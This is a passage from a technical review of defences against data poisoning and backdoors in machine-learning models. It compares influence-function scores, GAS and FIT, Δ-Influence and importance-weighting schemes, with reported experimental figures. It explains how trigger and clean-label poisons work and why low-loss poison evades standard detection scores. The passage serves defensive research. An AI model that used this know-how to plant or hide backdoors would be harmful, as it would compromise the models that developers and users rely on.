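When the query is the clean image, deleting all of the poison and retraining does not change the output. The poison's exact impact score would therefore be zero, so estimating it more accurately could not help. The same deletion reverses the output when the query is the triggered image.

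Real networks use many of the same parameters for image content and the trigger, so the separation is less complete, but it can still be nearly total. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) removed about 90% of the poisoned examples from a backdoored image classifier's training set and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on clean data changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

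A defender who has an attacked input can use it as the query, paired with the label the attacker wants. Without one, the defender can use self-influence instead.

### Why the scores are noisy

Even with a suitable query, the scores can be unreliable in deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with actual retraining using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. They began with Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute the Hessian exactly there, which rules out an inaccurate Hessian as the cause of any disagreement. The correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to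 0.56.

The scores were less accurate for deeper networks. For each network's hardest handwritten digit, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's correlation was 0.36 for the hardest test image and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. These figures cover only the 40 training images with the highest scores. In the smallest image network, lower-ranked scores were much less accurate than the top ones, but this matters less to a defender looking for extreme cases.

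On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable way to check the scores. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes over the full training set, without removing any examples, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. They suggested that groups of examples would give more reliable measurements than single ones.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation. They found that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity than the effect of retraining without an example. Retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the trained model. Damping also keeps the parameters close to their current values. If training stopped early, retraining includes further progress on the other examples,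 which the formula leaves out. On every task they tried, these differences were larger than the errors from linear extrapolation and from inverting the Hessian inexactly.

They call the quantity that influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ̂) + δ ℓ_z(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the trained model, and Dᵢ measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the trained model's output. The last term penalises movement of the parameters, with λ as the damping constant. For deletion (δ = −1/n), the objective rewards a higher loss on example z, so the model should unlearn z while changing as little else as possible. For a 20-layer network on handwritten digits, influence scores had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 with the PBRF.

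Researchers still use this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges the scores of whole groups against the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples. But a defender who deletes suspected examples normally retrains the model, and a score that closely matches the PBRF may not accurately predict the effect of retraining. The error from the linear approximation also rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once, as a defender would when deleting a group of poisons.

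### Influence across many training runs

Newer accounts attribute much of the disagreement between impact scores and retraining to chance. If deleting an example raises the query loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, comparing a single run with the example to a single run without it is almost useless. A researcher would need about 800 runs of each kind for the average shift to be twice its standard error.

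In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues define influence as a change in the distribution of models that training can produce. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because in their test the predictions for individual runs had almost no correlation with the measured results, but the averages over many runs agreed closely.

Fixing the random seed does not remove the noise. With a fixed batch size, deleting one example moves others into different batches, and small early differences can lead to a very different final model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose deletion should most reduce the validation loss, then removed them. Accuracy rose more when they averaged the scores over ten models than when they used each model's own scores.

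They also provide some theoretical support for influence functions in networks. Under certain conditions, the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, tracked through a whole training run, converges to the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't need the loss to be bowl-shaped, but it assumes that training settles at a minimum, and developers often stop before then.

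An average can still miss a data point's effect on how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression task, removing one point hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more. For poison, the average is still a sensible measure. As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, the attacker does not know the victim's random seed, so the poison has to work across most possible runs.

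*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) accounts for training randomness in its score. It measures how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with a set of examples from models trained without it. The score, μ, is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves. At μ = 0, the test does no better than chance. With a cut-off halfway between the curves, it is wrong 31% of the time at μ = 1 and 7% of the time at μ = 3.

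Training hundreds of models would take too much compute, so the f-INE algorithm collects its measurements during a single training run. At each update, it records the gradient similarity for a random batch that includes the examples and for one that excludes them. It then estimates μ from the difference between the two sets of measurements.

Panda and colleagues tested how consistent the scores were across random seeds. On a scale where 1 is ideal, f-INE reached 0.938, compared with 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn. Consistency alone doesn't show that a score is useful, since fixed random numbers would be perfectly consistent. But f-INE was also better than the other methods at finding mislabelled handwritten digits, and the team has applied it to poisoned instructions for a language model.

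### Self-influence as a test for clean images

Self-influence would be the most convenient score for a defender because it requires no attacked input. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether it could pick clean images out of a poisoned CIFAR-10 by selecting the 100 least suspicious images in each class, 1,000 in total. Precision is the share of the 100 images selected from the attacked class that are clean.

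| Attack | Random choice | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| Narcissus (clean-label backdoor) | 90% | 88.3% |
| Poison Frogs (clean-label, targeted) | 90% | 91.7% |
| BadNets (patch and changed label) | 66.7% | 70.3% |

Self-influence did worse than chance on two attacks and slightly better on the other two. Under label flipping, 28 of the 100 chosen images had the wrong label, compared with about 17 expected from random choice. The calculation took five and a half hours on one graphics card, after an hour and a half of training the model. Zeng and colleagues concluded that self-influence and the other existing scores they tried were not precise enough, and developed a method that learns the weights instead.

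The label-flipping result is surprising. Pruthi and colleagues found that mislabelled CIFAR-10 images tend to have high self-influence, so choosing the images with low scores should beat chance. One possible explanation is that a targeted attack changes many labels in the same way. The network can then learn the errors as a pattern, and each wrong label has less effect on its own loss.

The ranking may also have been reversed. Zeng and colleagues define suspicion as the negative of the self-influence function's output. This correctly ranks examples with high self-influence as suspicious under Koh and Liang's sign convention, but ranks them as clean under the opposite convention, which would explain a result well below chance. It is unclear from the description which convention they used. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a self-influence ranking when the attack is unknown, but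 it does not prove that self-influence carries no information about poison.

### Why large gradients swamp the score

Standard impact scores can fail even when an attacked input is known and can serve as the query. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this with a deliberately easy task. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, using 10,000 clean images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained with the zeros always classified such digits as "airplane", whereas networks trained without them classified the digits almost at random, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible.

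The next query was a new handwritten zero. None of the four standard scores tested consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions ranked images of frogs highest, although frogs belong to the other class.

The cause lies in the gradient, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

∇ℓ_z(θ) = (change in loss per unit of output) × (change in output per unit of θ)

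For a two-class network with the usual loss, the first factor has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the training label. A poisoned example with p = 0.9999 has a factor of 0.0001, while a clean photograph with p = 0.8 has a factor of 0.2. If the other factors are equally large, the photograph's gradient is 2,000 times as long. The photograph can then outrank the poisoned example even if its gradient's direction is only 1% as similar to that of the query's gradient.

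The zeros were easy to learn, and training on each one helped the network fit the others, so their losses were often several orders of magnitude lower than those of the photographs. The poisoned examples in a successful attack generally reinforce one another in this way, and the standard scores rank each one as unimportant as a result.

Scores that use only the final model are affected most, because by then the network has fitted the poison. TracIn also uses earlier stages of training, when the poison's loss was higher, but its original version scores each example only on the batches that contain it. In the experiment with the zeros, the poison's typical loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within one pass through the data, so two nearly identical zeros could get very different scores just because they were in different batches. Scoring every example at the same checkpoints avoids this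 problem.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which they call renormalisation. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, it gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

GAS(z, q) = Σ ηₜ · [∇ℓ_z(θₜ) · ∇ℓ_q(θₜ)] / [‖∇ℓ_z(θₜ)‖ ‖∇ℓ_q(θₜ)‖]

As in TracIn, the sum runs over checkpoints. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A poisoned example with a tiny loss can now score as highly as any other. In the test with the zeros, zeros consistently ranked in the top five under all the renormalised scores, and GAS did best.

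A variant, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one experiment, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the length of the attacked image's gradient. Without separate normalisation, these two layers can mask evidence from the layers between them.

Longer gradients move the model further, but GAS discards this information when it renormalises them. It therefore measures how consistently an example pushed the model in the query's direction, rather than estimating how much the example changed the query loss. GAS also needs a query, because the cosine between a gradient and itself is always 1, which would give every example the same self-influence.

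### Recognising an attacked input

GAS can also help to find the attacked input. If an attacker controls only a few training examples, each of them must have an unusually strong effect on the target. Ordinary predictions tend to rest on many weak influences. Hammoudeh and Lowd's procedure, FIT, looks for this difference:

1. Take a pool of test inputs, and pair each one with the model's own prediction.
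2. Compute GAS between each test input and every training example.
3. For each test input, subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort.
4. Rank the test inputs by their κ-th largest result, where κ is a small number that the defender chooses.

The scores for a clean test input are usually roughly bell-shaped, while those for an attacked input include a separate group of very high scores from the poisoned training examples. Using the κ-th largest score instead of the largest prevents a single unusual training example from causing a clean input to be flagged.

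The defender then deletes the training examples with extreme scores for the most suspicious input, retrains the model and checks its prediction. If the model still gives the attacker's label, the defender repeats the process. The table shows the results with GAS when the defender starts from a randomly chosen attacked input.

| Attack | Success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in clean accuracy |
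|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0 |
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0 |

For the image backdoor, this amounts to about 130 poisoned images and 50 clean ones, from a training set of 10,000. The clean-label attack, by Zhu and colleagues, has 50 poisons among 25,000 images. Removing about two-thirds of the poisons was enough. Deep k-NN, an earlier defence designed for that attack, removed 4.3% of the clean data on average.

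The procedure continues until the attack success rate on the chosen input reaches zero, so a better test is whether the cleaned model resists other inputs with the same trigger. For the image backdoor, the success rate on such inputs fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. For the speech backdoor, it fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS. One attacked input is therefore enough to find most of the poison, but a defender who stops when that input is fixed may leave a weakened backdoor.

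FIT also found attacked inputs in the pool well. It ranked those with backdoor triggers almost perfectly. The clean-label attack has only one target, which FIT ranked first about three times in four. When Hammoudeh and Lowd altered this attack to lower its influence scores, their measure of how well GAS found the poison fell from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

The approach depends on the poisoned examples being both rare and influential. If there are fewer than κ of them, it may miss them. If they make up a large part of the data, such as 10%, they no longer look like outliers.

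### Δ-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, a different team from the developers of LoRIF, also start from an attacked input but do not renormalise the gradients. They look at how each training example's score changes when they alter the query. Their method has five steps:

1. Take one test image that the attack has caused the model to misclassify. Use EK-FAC to compute every training example's influence on the model's wrong answer.
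2. Make several altered copies of the image. Give each one a random new label and a common distortion, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of colour.
3. Compute the influence scores again for each copy, and subtract the original scores.
4. Count how many copies produce a drop larger than a threshold, τ. Flag a training example if nearly all of them do.
5. Delete the flagged examples and retrain.

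The poisoned training examples strengthen the link between the image and the attacker's label. When the label changes, the same examples make the model less likely to predict the new label, so their scores fall. This assumes that positive scores mean support, but the paper's formula has Koh and Liang's minus sign, which would make the scores rise.

Clean training images from the attacker's chosen class can also lose influence when the label changes, because they support that label too. The distortions and the vote help to separate them from the poison, because clean images' scores move in different directions from one distorted copy to the next, while the poison's scores fall almost every time. With BadNets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, changing only the label found 99.1% of the poison with a precision of 3.1%. Changing only the image found 50.6% with a precision of 7.6%, and changing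 both found 96.9% with a precision of 37.3%.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier, with 50,000 training images in each dataset. BadNets adds a small patch and changes the label. The frequency trigger adds a faint pattern across the whole image and also changes the label. Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, makes changes too small to notice. The table gives precision followed by recall, averaged over three random seeds.

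| Dataset and attack | Poisons | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 1.4% / 70.6% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 1.0% / 49.8% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 500 | 1.9% / 93.6% | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 0.5% / 96.8% | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
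| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 0.2% / 48.0% | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 350 | 1.4% / 100% | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

After retraining, Δ-Influence brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six settings, while no other method did so in more than three. Δ-Influence still has low precision. Judging by the percentages, it flagged about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisons for the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10. Plain EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set. TRAK had perfect recall for BadNets on CIFAR-100 because it flagged about half of the data.

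Deleting a few thousand clean images lowered the retrained models' accuracy only slightly. In the Witches' Brew experiments, accuracy after removal was 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.9% on CIFAR-100. When Li and colleagues instead removed only the poisons that Δ-Influence had missed, and no clean images, accuracy was 92.2% and 72.8%. The false alarms therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues report very small losses in the other CIFAR settings too.

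The difference between the methods is clearer on Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs. Against BadNets, both EK-FAC and Δ-Influence cut attack success to below 1%, but accuracy after removal was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Δ-Influence. Using ten attacked images instead of one raised Δ-Influence's precision from 49.0% to 67.2%, though accuracy hardly changed. EK-FAC gained more from the extra images, reaching 77.8% accuracy with a similar vote across the ten.

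The Witches' Brew results also show that recall can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poison, yet removing it along with the false alarms cut attack success to 0%. Removing the other 80.6% of the poison left attack success at 100%. Apparently, most of the poisoned images contributed little to the attack, and the method found the ones it depended on. To stop the frequency-trigger attack, however, the defender had to remove nearly all of the poison.

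### What the defender must already know

Δ-Influence requires one test image that the defender knows the attack has affected. Li and colleagues suggest that this image could come from deliberate stress tests or from monitoring the model in use.

Using a known poisoned training image as the query instead is unreliable. Against Witches' Brew, this worked on CIFAR-100 but failed on CIFAR-10, where attack success stayed at 100%. The attack's changes to the training images do not appear in the target image, so one poisoned image may have little influence on another.

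FIT requires less knowledge of the attack, because the defender does not have to know which test input was affected, but the pool must include at least one affected input. A backdoor produces no unusual scores if its trigger never appears in the pool. FIT also requires checkpoints saved during training, whereas Δ-Influence works from the final model.

Both methods need the full training set and the model's gradients, and both have thresholds to set. Li and colleagues chose theirs by measuring detection accuracy and false alarms on a small validation set, which requires knowing which validation examples are poisoned. They say that a threshold of 0, with one dissenting vote allowed, usually works well. With FIT, the defender can adjust the threshold until the model no longer misclassifies the attacked input.

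## How is a score turned into a training weight?

The ideal weight is proportional to the probability that an example is clean. Defenders rarely know that probability, so they choose a curve that turns suspicion scores into weights. How well the weights work depends on the curve and how long the model trains.

### The ideal weight

Suppose clean examples come from a distribution p and poisoned ones from a distribution r. The collected data then follows the mixture

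q(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε r(x)

where x is a whole example, including its label. The defender wants the average loss on clean data but can only sample from q. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the standard identity that connects the two:

E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · ℓ(x) ] = E_p[ ℓ(x) ]

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. If a kind of example is ten times as common in the collected data as in clean data, each example of that kind gets a weight of 0.1.

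By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example is clean is (1 − ε)p(x)/q(x). Therefore

p(x)/q(x) = P(clean | x) / (1 − ε)

The weight is 0 for an example that is certainly poisoned and 1/(1 − ε) for one that is certainly clean. The weighted loss divides by the total weight, so the constant factor 1/(1 − ε) cancels, and the defender can use each example's probability of being clean as its weight.

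For example, suppose 5% of the collected examples are poisoned, and a feature occurs in 2% of clean examples and 90% of poisoned ones. The feature's frequency in the collected data is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.4%, so an example with the feature gets a weight of 2/6.4, or about 0.31. An example without it gets 98/93.6, or about 1.05.

| | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
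| With the feature | 190 | 450 | 0.31 |
| Without the feature | 9,310 | 50 | 1.05 |

The poison now has a weight of about 193 out of a total of 10,000, so its share has fallen from 5% to 1.9%.

That remainder may still be enough for an attack. In *HINT*, Van, Carey and Wu (2023) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with two targeted attacks and trained networks from scratch. Without a defence, one attack succeeded in all five trials and the other in four.

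Clean and poisoned examples with the feature also get the same weight. The weights make the feature as rare as it is in clean data, but 70% of the weight on examples with the feature is still on poisoned ones. If the feature is a backdoor trigger, a flexible model will still learn that the trigger usually goes with the attacker's label. Deleting every example with the feature would cut the poison rate to 0.5%, but it would also remove all the clean examples with the feature.

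Better evidence reduces the poison's remaining share of the weight. Adding a second, independent feature with the same frequencies lowers it to about 0.9%.

A defender can estimate the ratio without knowing ε or r by comparing the feature's frequency in the collected data with its frequency in a trusted set, but small trusted sets give poor estimates. A set of 100 clean examples has a 13% chance of containing none with the feature, which would make the weight 0. If five examples have the feature, the weight is 0.78.

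### Choosing a curve

Most impact scores are not probabilities. A common approach is to rescale them to a suspicion score v, from 0 for the least suspicious example to 1 for the most suspicious, and then convert v to a training weight with a simple function. The steepness and cut-off values in this table are illustrative.

| Mapping | Weight | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1 if v < 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
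| Linear | 1 − v | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Concave | 1 − v² | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Convex | 1 − √(2v − v²) | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | e^(−5v) | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(10(v − 0.5))) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A softmax divides each exponential weight by the sum of all the weights. This changes nothing over a whole dataset, because the weighted loss already divides by the total weight. But in a small batch, a suspicious example can get a large weight if the other examples look even more suspicious.

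The sigmoid has a theoretical justification. Apply Bayes' rule to the score itself:

P(clean | v) = 1 / (1 + [ε/(1 − ε)] · r(v)/p(v))

This is exactly a sigmoid if the logarithm of r(v)/p(v) increases linearly with the score, for example when the clean and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. A likelihood-ratio mapping estimates p(v) and r(v) instead of assuming a shape, so it requires both clean and poisoned examples. Other methods avoid choosing a curve by learning the weights from a trusted set or inferring them as probabilities during training.

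### A worked case: regression

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, compared several of these mappings on models that predict a number, such as a house price. Their score uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a data point. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, so the growth rate indicates how many dimensions the data fills locally. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of these distances, the estimate is

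LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_max) ]⁻¹

The suspicion score is the average LID of a point's neighbours divided by the point's own LID, so a point whose LID equals that average scores 1. An attack that moves a point away from the normal data changes the distances used to estimate LID. In one illustration, a poisoned point scored 2.89.

One version of the defence estimates how scores are distributed among normal and poisoned examples, limits the likelihood ratio to between 0 and 1, and fits the sigmoid ½(1 − tanh(az − b)) to it, where z is the score. The defender must know how poisoned examples tend to score, perhaps from simulating an attack.

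A second version, which doesn't require this knowledge, rescales the scores and applies the linear, concave or convex curve. (The paper gives the linear formula as 1/v, but its description fits 1 − v.) The convex curve did best of the three, with average errors 9% to 58% lower on four of the five datasets.

The next table shows the change in mean squared error compared with an undefended model, under the stronger of two attacks and averaged over poison rates up to 20%. TRIM is an earlier defence that repeatedly trains on only the examples with the smallest errors. It requires a rough estimate of how many examples are clean. Huber regression limits the influence of large errors.

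| Dataset | Features | Likelihood ratio | Convex curve | TRIM | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −87% | −67% | −38% | +100% |
| Radio transmissions | 111 | −21% | 0% | +32% | +29% |
| Loan interest rates | 88 | −8% | −12% | −2% | +22% |
| Electrical grid | 12 | −4% | −3% | −7% | −7% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −81% | −76% | −86% | −36% |

The weights did better than TRIM on the three datasets with many features but slightly worse on the two with few. With few features, the LID values of normal and poisoned points overlap more. Without an attack, every defence did about as well as the undefended model.

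These conditions favour reweighting. The attacks aimed to increase the general error, which falls as the poisoned examples are given less weight. The training sets had at most 840 examples, and Weerasinghe and colleagues note that the data was highly redundant, so giving less weight to clean examples did little harm.

### How much data is left?

Effective sample size measures how much information a set of weights discards:

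n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the losses of individual examples vary independently and by the same amount, the weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average over n_eff examples. In the example with 10,000 training examples, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 10,323, so the effective sample size is about 9,690, only 3% smaller than the actual one.

Other curves reduce the effective sample size much more. If suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it falls to 83% of the original with the concave curve, 75% with the linear one and 48% with the convex one. The convex curve did best in the regression experiments but reduces the effective sample size most, so it may be a poor choice where clean examples are scarce or varied. Effective sample size also doesn't measure how clean the remaining data is. A defender who deleted all the clean examples and kept 1,000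 poisoned ones with equal weights would still have an effective sample size of 1,000.

### Combining several scores

Scores can be multiplied together, like independent pieces of evidence in Bayes' rule, but this only works if every score is informative. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) combined a gradient-based score with information about the source of each example, such as the contributor's record and whether anyone had verified the data. When the source information was random noise, the product did up to 85% worse than the gradient score alone.

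Their alternative applies one softmax to the gradient score and another to the source information, then averages the two, so a single low score can no longer reduce the weight to almost nothing. A further version checks whether the two kinds of score agree, and uses only the gradient score if they don't. The tests used five fairly small datasets, with up to 32,561 examples, and attacks that changed labels, so they don't show how the blend would handle a backdoor.

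### Turning influence into a chance of selection

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Less Is Better*, used influence scores to decide which examples to keep. Let φ be an example's influence on the loss over a validation set, with the sign convention that positive scores are harmful. They compared three rules for the probability π of keeping the example:

- **Cut-off:** π = 1 if φ ≤ 0, otherwise 0
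- **Linear:** π = −αφ, limited to the range from 0 to 1
- **Sigmoid:** π = 1 / (1 + exp[αφ / (φ_max − φ_min)])

The constant α sets the steepness of the sigmoid. In the toy model of nine clean 10s and one poisoned 110, the poisoned value has an influence of 900 on a clean query, and each clean value has an influence of −100. With α = 2, the sigmoid gives the poisoned value a 14% chance of being kept and each clean value a 55% chance. With α = 10, the chances are about 0.01% and 73%.

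These ten scores add up to zero, as influence scores do in general when the model is at a minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. Even a clean dataset will therefore normally contain examples with positive scores, and a cut-off at zero will delete them.

The team tested the rules on 14 datasets using logistic regression, a simple classifier, and kept 95% of the training data each time. They measured the loss on a separate test set not used in the influence calculation. Compared with training on the full dataset, the sigmoid rule gave a lower loss on 12 datasets, though often by a tiny margin, and the cut-off gave a higher loss on nine. On one advertising dataset, the loss was 0.450 with the full data, 0.449 with the sigmoid and 0.574 with the cut-off.

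The cut-off did very well on the validation set but failed on the test set, because it relied too heavily on small differences in influence. It removes an example that scores just above zero but keeps one just below. With a more gradual curve, small errors in the scores change the model less. The results are for ordinary and mislabelled data, and the scores used ordinary validation examples as the query, so all three rules could have missed a backdoor.

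The remaining examples have full weight. Other sampling methods multiply the loss of each selected example by 1/π, where π is its probability of being selected, so that the expected loss is the same as on the full dataset. Sampling this way saves computation when the data is good, but when the data is poisoned, the reweighting would undo the defence.

### Smaller steps or fewer steps

A defender can apply a weight of 0.1 by multiplying an example's loss by 0.1 or by including the example in only about one out of ten passes through the training data. Both methods give the same average gradient, but the first uses a tenth of the example's normal gradient in every pass, while the second uses the full gradient in the passes that include the example.

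An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, found that sampling still does better than weighting when training uses random batches, and they attribute the difference to the stability of training. In a toy calculation with a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, an example with weight 1 moves the guess a tenth of the way towards its own value, but one with weight 25 moves it two and a half times the full distance, so it overshoots. Large weights are more of a problem when correcting for rare groups, which may need them, than when defending against poison, where the ideal weights never exceed 1/(1 − ε).

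Sampling could weaken a backdoor more than loss weighting does if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the backdoor's strength depends on the number of training steps on poisoned data. Sampling poisoned examples less often reduces the number of these steps, while loss weighting only makes them smaller.

The effect of a weight also depends on whether the defender draws a new sample for each pass or a single sample before training. If 500 poisoned examples each have a weight of 0.1, repeated draws will eventually include nearly all of them, whereas a single draw keeps about 50 and permanently removes the rest. Zahn and colleagues train on only the 70% of examples with the highest weights, because complete exclusion gives a stronger defence.

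### When weights lose their effect

A large network can often fit every training example, and then the training weights may hardly affect the final model. Byrd and Lipton trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, similar to the 78% agreement between networks trained with the same class weights but different random seeds.

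The team found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. But with the most extreme weights, the results took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers normally fine-tuned BERT for only three or four passes, and the weights still had an effect at that point.

The two-parameter toy backdoor shows why the effect fades. There, a multiplies an image's ordinary content, b multiplies the trigger, and the attacker's label is −1. With weight w on the poison, the loss is

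½(a − 1)² + (w/2)(a + b + 1)²

This is zero at a = 1 and b = −2 for every positive w. A weight of 0.01 therefore leads to the same backdoor as a weight of 1, and training stops favoring the backdoor only when w = 0.

The weight w does change how long this takes. If a is already 1 and b starts at 0, the output on a triggered image after training time t is −1 + 2e^(−wt). The output turns negative at t = 0.69/w, which is 0.69 for a weight of 1 and 69 for a weight of 0.01. A defender who stops training at time 10 would avoid the backdoor with a weight of 0.01 but not with a weight of 1.

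Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, can make the difference permanent. Add a penalty of (λ/2)b² to the loss and again hold a at 1. The final output on a triggered image is then

(λ − w) / (λ + w)

With λ = 0.1, this is −0.82 for a poison weight of 1 and +0.82 for a weight of 0.01. A large b now adds a penalty to the loss, and fitting a lightly weighted poison doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset it. However, the same weight of 0.01 would fail if λ were 0.001, so the weight's effect depends on λ, which is unrelated to how suspicious the example is.

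Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect, but they too saw no principled way to choose its strength. Dropout did not restore the effect. Removing part of a class before training changed the final predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of the weights fades and that L2 regularisation partly restores it.

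### Replies to Byrd and Lipton

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained why the effect of the weights fades in classifiers trained with the usual losses. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its outputs larger. The loss on an example then behaves like e^(−m), where m is the margin, or how far the output lies on the correct side of the boundary. A weight of 0.01 has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the margin, because 0.01 is about e^(−4.6). This fixed amount matters less as training continues and the margins grow.

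When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, its boundary provably approaches the one with the largest margin, whatever the positive weights are. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. If the model cannot separate the classes perfectly, the weights still affect where the boundary ends up.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading effect of weights to the loss's exponential tail and replaces it with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. A weight of 0.01 then has the same effect as multiplying the margin by 100, however large the margin grows. In image experiments, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% compared with the weighted standard loss. But a model that fits all its training data still fits the poisoned examples, so changing the loss alone may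 not remove a backdoor.

Another option is to train fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studied retraining only a network's last layer, where the model often cannot fit every example. Weights still worked there, but the usual formula made them too small. When a minority class makes up 20% of the data, the usual formula gives it a weight of 80/20 = 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the paper's formula gives 7. With more than two parameters for every five examples, no weight makes the two classes' error rates equal.

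In this setting, weighting also did better than discarding examples from the larger class, because it kept more data. Removal succeeded in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but there the network could fit every training example, so the results don't conflict. However, retraining only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and they may already detect a trigger.

The case for early stopping has become clearer too. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two and 10 each of the others. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With a weighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model shows the same difference in speed but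 reaches the same solution with or without weights.

All these studies weighted whole classes or groups, usually to help rare ones, so they are only indirect evidence about poison. They suggest that a small weight mainly delays a large network's learning from a poisoned example. Stopping early could help if the network learns the clean data first. Weights should also keep more of their effect in language model pretraining, where the model usually trains on most of the text only once or a few times and does not fit all of it.

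### Changing the examples instead

HINT, short for Healthy Influential-Noise based Training, keeps the influential examples at full weight but alters their content. Van and colleagues designed it for image classifiers. It requires a clean validation set, which contained 1,000 images in their experiments, and has four steps:

1. Train the network briefly on all the data.
2. Calculate each training image's influence on the validation loss, and select the images with the largest scores, whether helpful or harmful. The default is half of the training set.
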